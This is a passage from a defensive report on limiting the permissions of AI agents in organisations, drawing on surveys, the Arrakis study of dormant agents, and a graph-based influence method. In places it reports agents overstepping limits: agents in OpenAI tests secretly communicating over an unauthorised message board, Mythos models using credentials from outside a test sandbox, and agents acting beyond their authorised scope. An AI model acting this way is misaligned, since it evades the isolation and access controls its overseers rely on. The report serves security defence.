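Sensitivity is a factor between 1 and 2. D is 0 if only the company as a whole contains both resources, 1 if they are in the same division, and higher if they share a smaller unit. The method uses the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. Supplier files belong to Finance and contracts to Legal, so D is 0. With a sensitivity of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. If the company's threshold is 0.5, the method treats the supplier agent as having a significant influence on the approval agent. The approval agent's decisions also release the supplier agent's payments,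 so the method flags the pair for what Parisel calls decision manipulation.

The theory also defines an agent's "effective autonomy" as its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. A company can then limit that total. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Arrakis found agents that could pass tasks to other agents with different credentials and receive the results without ever being given those agents' permissions.

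The invented example shows a weakness in the method. Suppose the company stops the approval agent from reading contracts. Everything that matters is now within Finance, so D is 1 and the distance falls to 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. This is below the threshold, so the method no longer flags the pair, although the fraud still works as before. A lower threshold would flag the pair, but also many harmless connections. It would be safer to ignore distance whenever one agent can influence another's approval decisions.

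The theory also depends on accurate information that many companies don't have. Someone must list every resource and its sensitivity, which approvals release which resources, and which agents can communicate with each other. It may be hard to establish even which agents can communicate. According to Pogorelec, the AI evaluator METR investigated OpenAI tests in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a way to use an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

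Parisel deliberately assumes the worst case, that any influence over an agent gives access to everything the agent can do, so the method will raise false alarms. It can also miss dangers, because it does not account for timing and assigns a distance of zero to two actions on the same resource, even if one reads a database and the other deletes it. The paper applies the method only to an invented company, so nobody yet knows how many of its warnings would be useful.

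Its main contribution is a list of connections for someone to check. A company with 30 agents has 870 possible agent-to-agent influences, counting each direction separately, which is far too many to check by hand but easy for a program. A smaller company can get much of the benefit by listing, for each agent that approves something, every person or agent that can write what it reads. In the example, this would show that the agent requesting payment also supplies the evidence for approving it. The company could then have the approval agent rely on bank details that only a person can change.

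### Can the agent get around the limits?

Tiffany and colleagues, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, assume that every tool call goes through their software and that the agent can't bypass it. That assumption fails if an agent finds a forgotten key or breaks into the server behind a tool. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that two OpenAI models, running without their usual safeguards, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders.

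The first result suggests that newer models may be less likely to use credentials they come across, but a company can't rely on that for security. The second shows that a capable agent may be able to bypass a limit if the system enforcing it has flaws. The policy software, like a credential broker, should therefore run on a separate, well-maintained machine, and the database or payment system should also enforce its own limits.

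### Do organisations apply the limits?

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026). Of those surveyed, 70% said they now let AI decide or do things "that would have required human approval a year ago", and only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

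A company that lets an agent reset passwords would count towards the 70%, and so would one that lets it change production servers, so the figure doesn't show that 70% of organisations let agents do whatever they like. The figures were much lower for more serious actions. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 29% were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes unsupervised, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access. These answers show what respondents were comfortable with, which may differ from what their organisations do.

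Illumio, which published the survey, sells technology for containing security breaches, and Security MEA's *Illumio Redefines Breach Containment for the AI Era* shows it promoting the kind of control that the survey's results favour. The answers may still be accurate, but Illumio had a reason to choose questions that would make containment look urgent. For example, its headline figure that 76% of organisations had an AI-related security issue or "warning sign" can include bad advice that nobody followed. The more specific answers are more useful. About a quarter of respondents said an agent or tool had connected to a system without security approval, and a similar share said AI had accessed data it shouldn't have. These figures may be underestimates, since about half of the organisations couldn't audit everything their agents did.

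Respondents also seemed to believe in access limits more than they used them. In the survey, 69% considered restricting AI's access more important than trying to foresee every threat. But when asked to pick their two main controls, only 25% chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which put it last. The other 75% may still define permitted actions, since they could pick only two controls. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio offers a plausible reason for the low ranking. Nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent, so companies plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do.

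A smaller survey, by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, found an even larger gap between belief and practice. It questioned 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed. According to Cequence, which commissioned the survey and sells security for AI agents, only 33% gave agents least-privilege access, so at least 61% must have been confident without doing so.

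TechInformed reports that 65% of respondents in the same survey said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, with 29% reporting measurable harm and 36% a near miss. At least 59% of all respondents had seen such an incident and were still confident about their agents' access, even if everyone who hadn't seen one was also confident. Some of that confidence may have been justified, because an agent can misuse a permission it needs. But the size of this overlap is a good reason to distrust other surveys that ask managers to rate their own controls.

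If both samples were random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points for the survey of 202 respondents and three for Illumio's survey of 1,100. Neither sample is likely to be random, and the choice of respondents may matter more than the sample size. The smaller survey covered only organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, so its figures don't describe companies in general.

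Two more surveys suggest why agents are hard to trace and limit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, an identity management company, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Its chief executive says agents inherit people's permissions and work under shared accounts, both problems Aembit's products are meant to solve.

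Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security company Netskope distributes, finds that 40% of organisations have agents that can write to email, 25% have agents that can write to code repositories and 8% have agents that can write to identity providers. Write access to identity providers is perhaps the most worrying. An identity provider controls who can log in to other systems, so an agent that can change it may be able to grant access it doesn't have itself. This is the gatekeeping that Parisel describes.

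Not every survey shows companies becoming more permissive. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations deployed autonomous agents said they either allowed some production changes based on automated tests alone or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Companies may have become more cautious, but such a large shift in a month would be surprising, and a different mix of respondents may explain part of the drop. The question also didn't separate companies that already allow such changes from those that only plan to.

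Organisations also give people and ordinary software more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. A software company's analysis of cloud systems found that people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. Organisations have had decades to apply least privilege to ordinary software and mostly haven't, so they probably won't do better with agents, whose needs are harder to predict.

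### Forgotten agents

Arrakis analysed thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks, instead of asking managers about them. Pogorelec reports that about 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days and 44% for 180 days, but these idle agents kept their credentials and connections.

The 60-day figure somewhat overstates the problem. An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 91 days, so on a typical day there is a one-in-three chance that its last run was more than 60 days ago. The 180-day figure is more reliable because it excludes any agent with a working quarterly schedule. By that measure, more than two in five agents still had access they apparently weren't using.

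An unused agent is dangerous if someone else can start it. About a quarter of the dormant agents could be started through an unsigned webhook, a web address that runs a program when it receives a message, without proof of who sent the message. So under the 60-day definition, roughly one enabled agent in five was both idle and open to being started from outside. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could run the agent with all its stored access. Nobody would expect its output, so an attack might go unnoticed for longer than one on an agent in daily use.

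Arrakis also found that 19% of agents had non-expiring keys or tokens written into their settings. Of the agents connected to at least one sensitive service, 99.4% had no verified protection against data loss on that connection, though some companies may have protection that Arrakis couldn't detect.

These figures are better evidence than managers' opinions, but they cover only the customers of Arrakis, a security vendor that benefits from finding dangerous agents. Companies that buy such a product may have more agents than most, or manage them more carefully. A company can find its own figure in an afternoon by checking when each enabled agent last ran.

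The remedy costs little compared with a new policy system. A company can suspend an agent's credentials after 90 days without use, allow longer for agents that run on a known schedule, and require the owner to restore access. Suspending the agent is safer than deleting it, because someone may still need it once a year. If nobody asks for it back within 12 months, the company can delete it.

### When the approval process is too slow

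AWS's report *Reimagine 2026* helps to explain why staff avoid security reviews. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, the report is based on confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes and held over nine months. The interviews can show how a problem arises but not what share of companies have it, because they were not a survey with fixed questions.

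Several of the organisations applied review processes designed for six-month IT projects to AI work that takes days. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. The company then has an agent that isn't in its inventory and whose access nobody has limited, even though the company's written policy is strict.

The report also cites an AWS-commissioned survey of European businesses by the research firm Strand Partners. Only 24% had a documented approach to responsible AI use, and 10% had a data governance strategy. The questions covered AI in general, so the results provide little evidence about access limits for agents. AWS sells AI services and would benefit from quicker approvals, so there is reason for some caution about its criticism of slow ones. But its account is believable and fits Nandakumara's explanation that companies avoid restrictions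 that interrupt useful work.

A company can follow the Five Eyes agencies' advice to use existing security processes without putting every agent through the same review. Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, sorts AI projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The answers determine each project's risk level and controls. A team that wants an agent to summarise public documents can then start within days with a ready-made, read-only credential, which leaves reviewers more time for agents that would change customer records.
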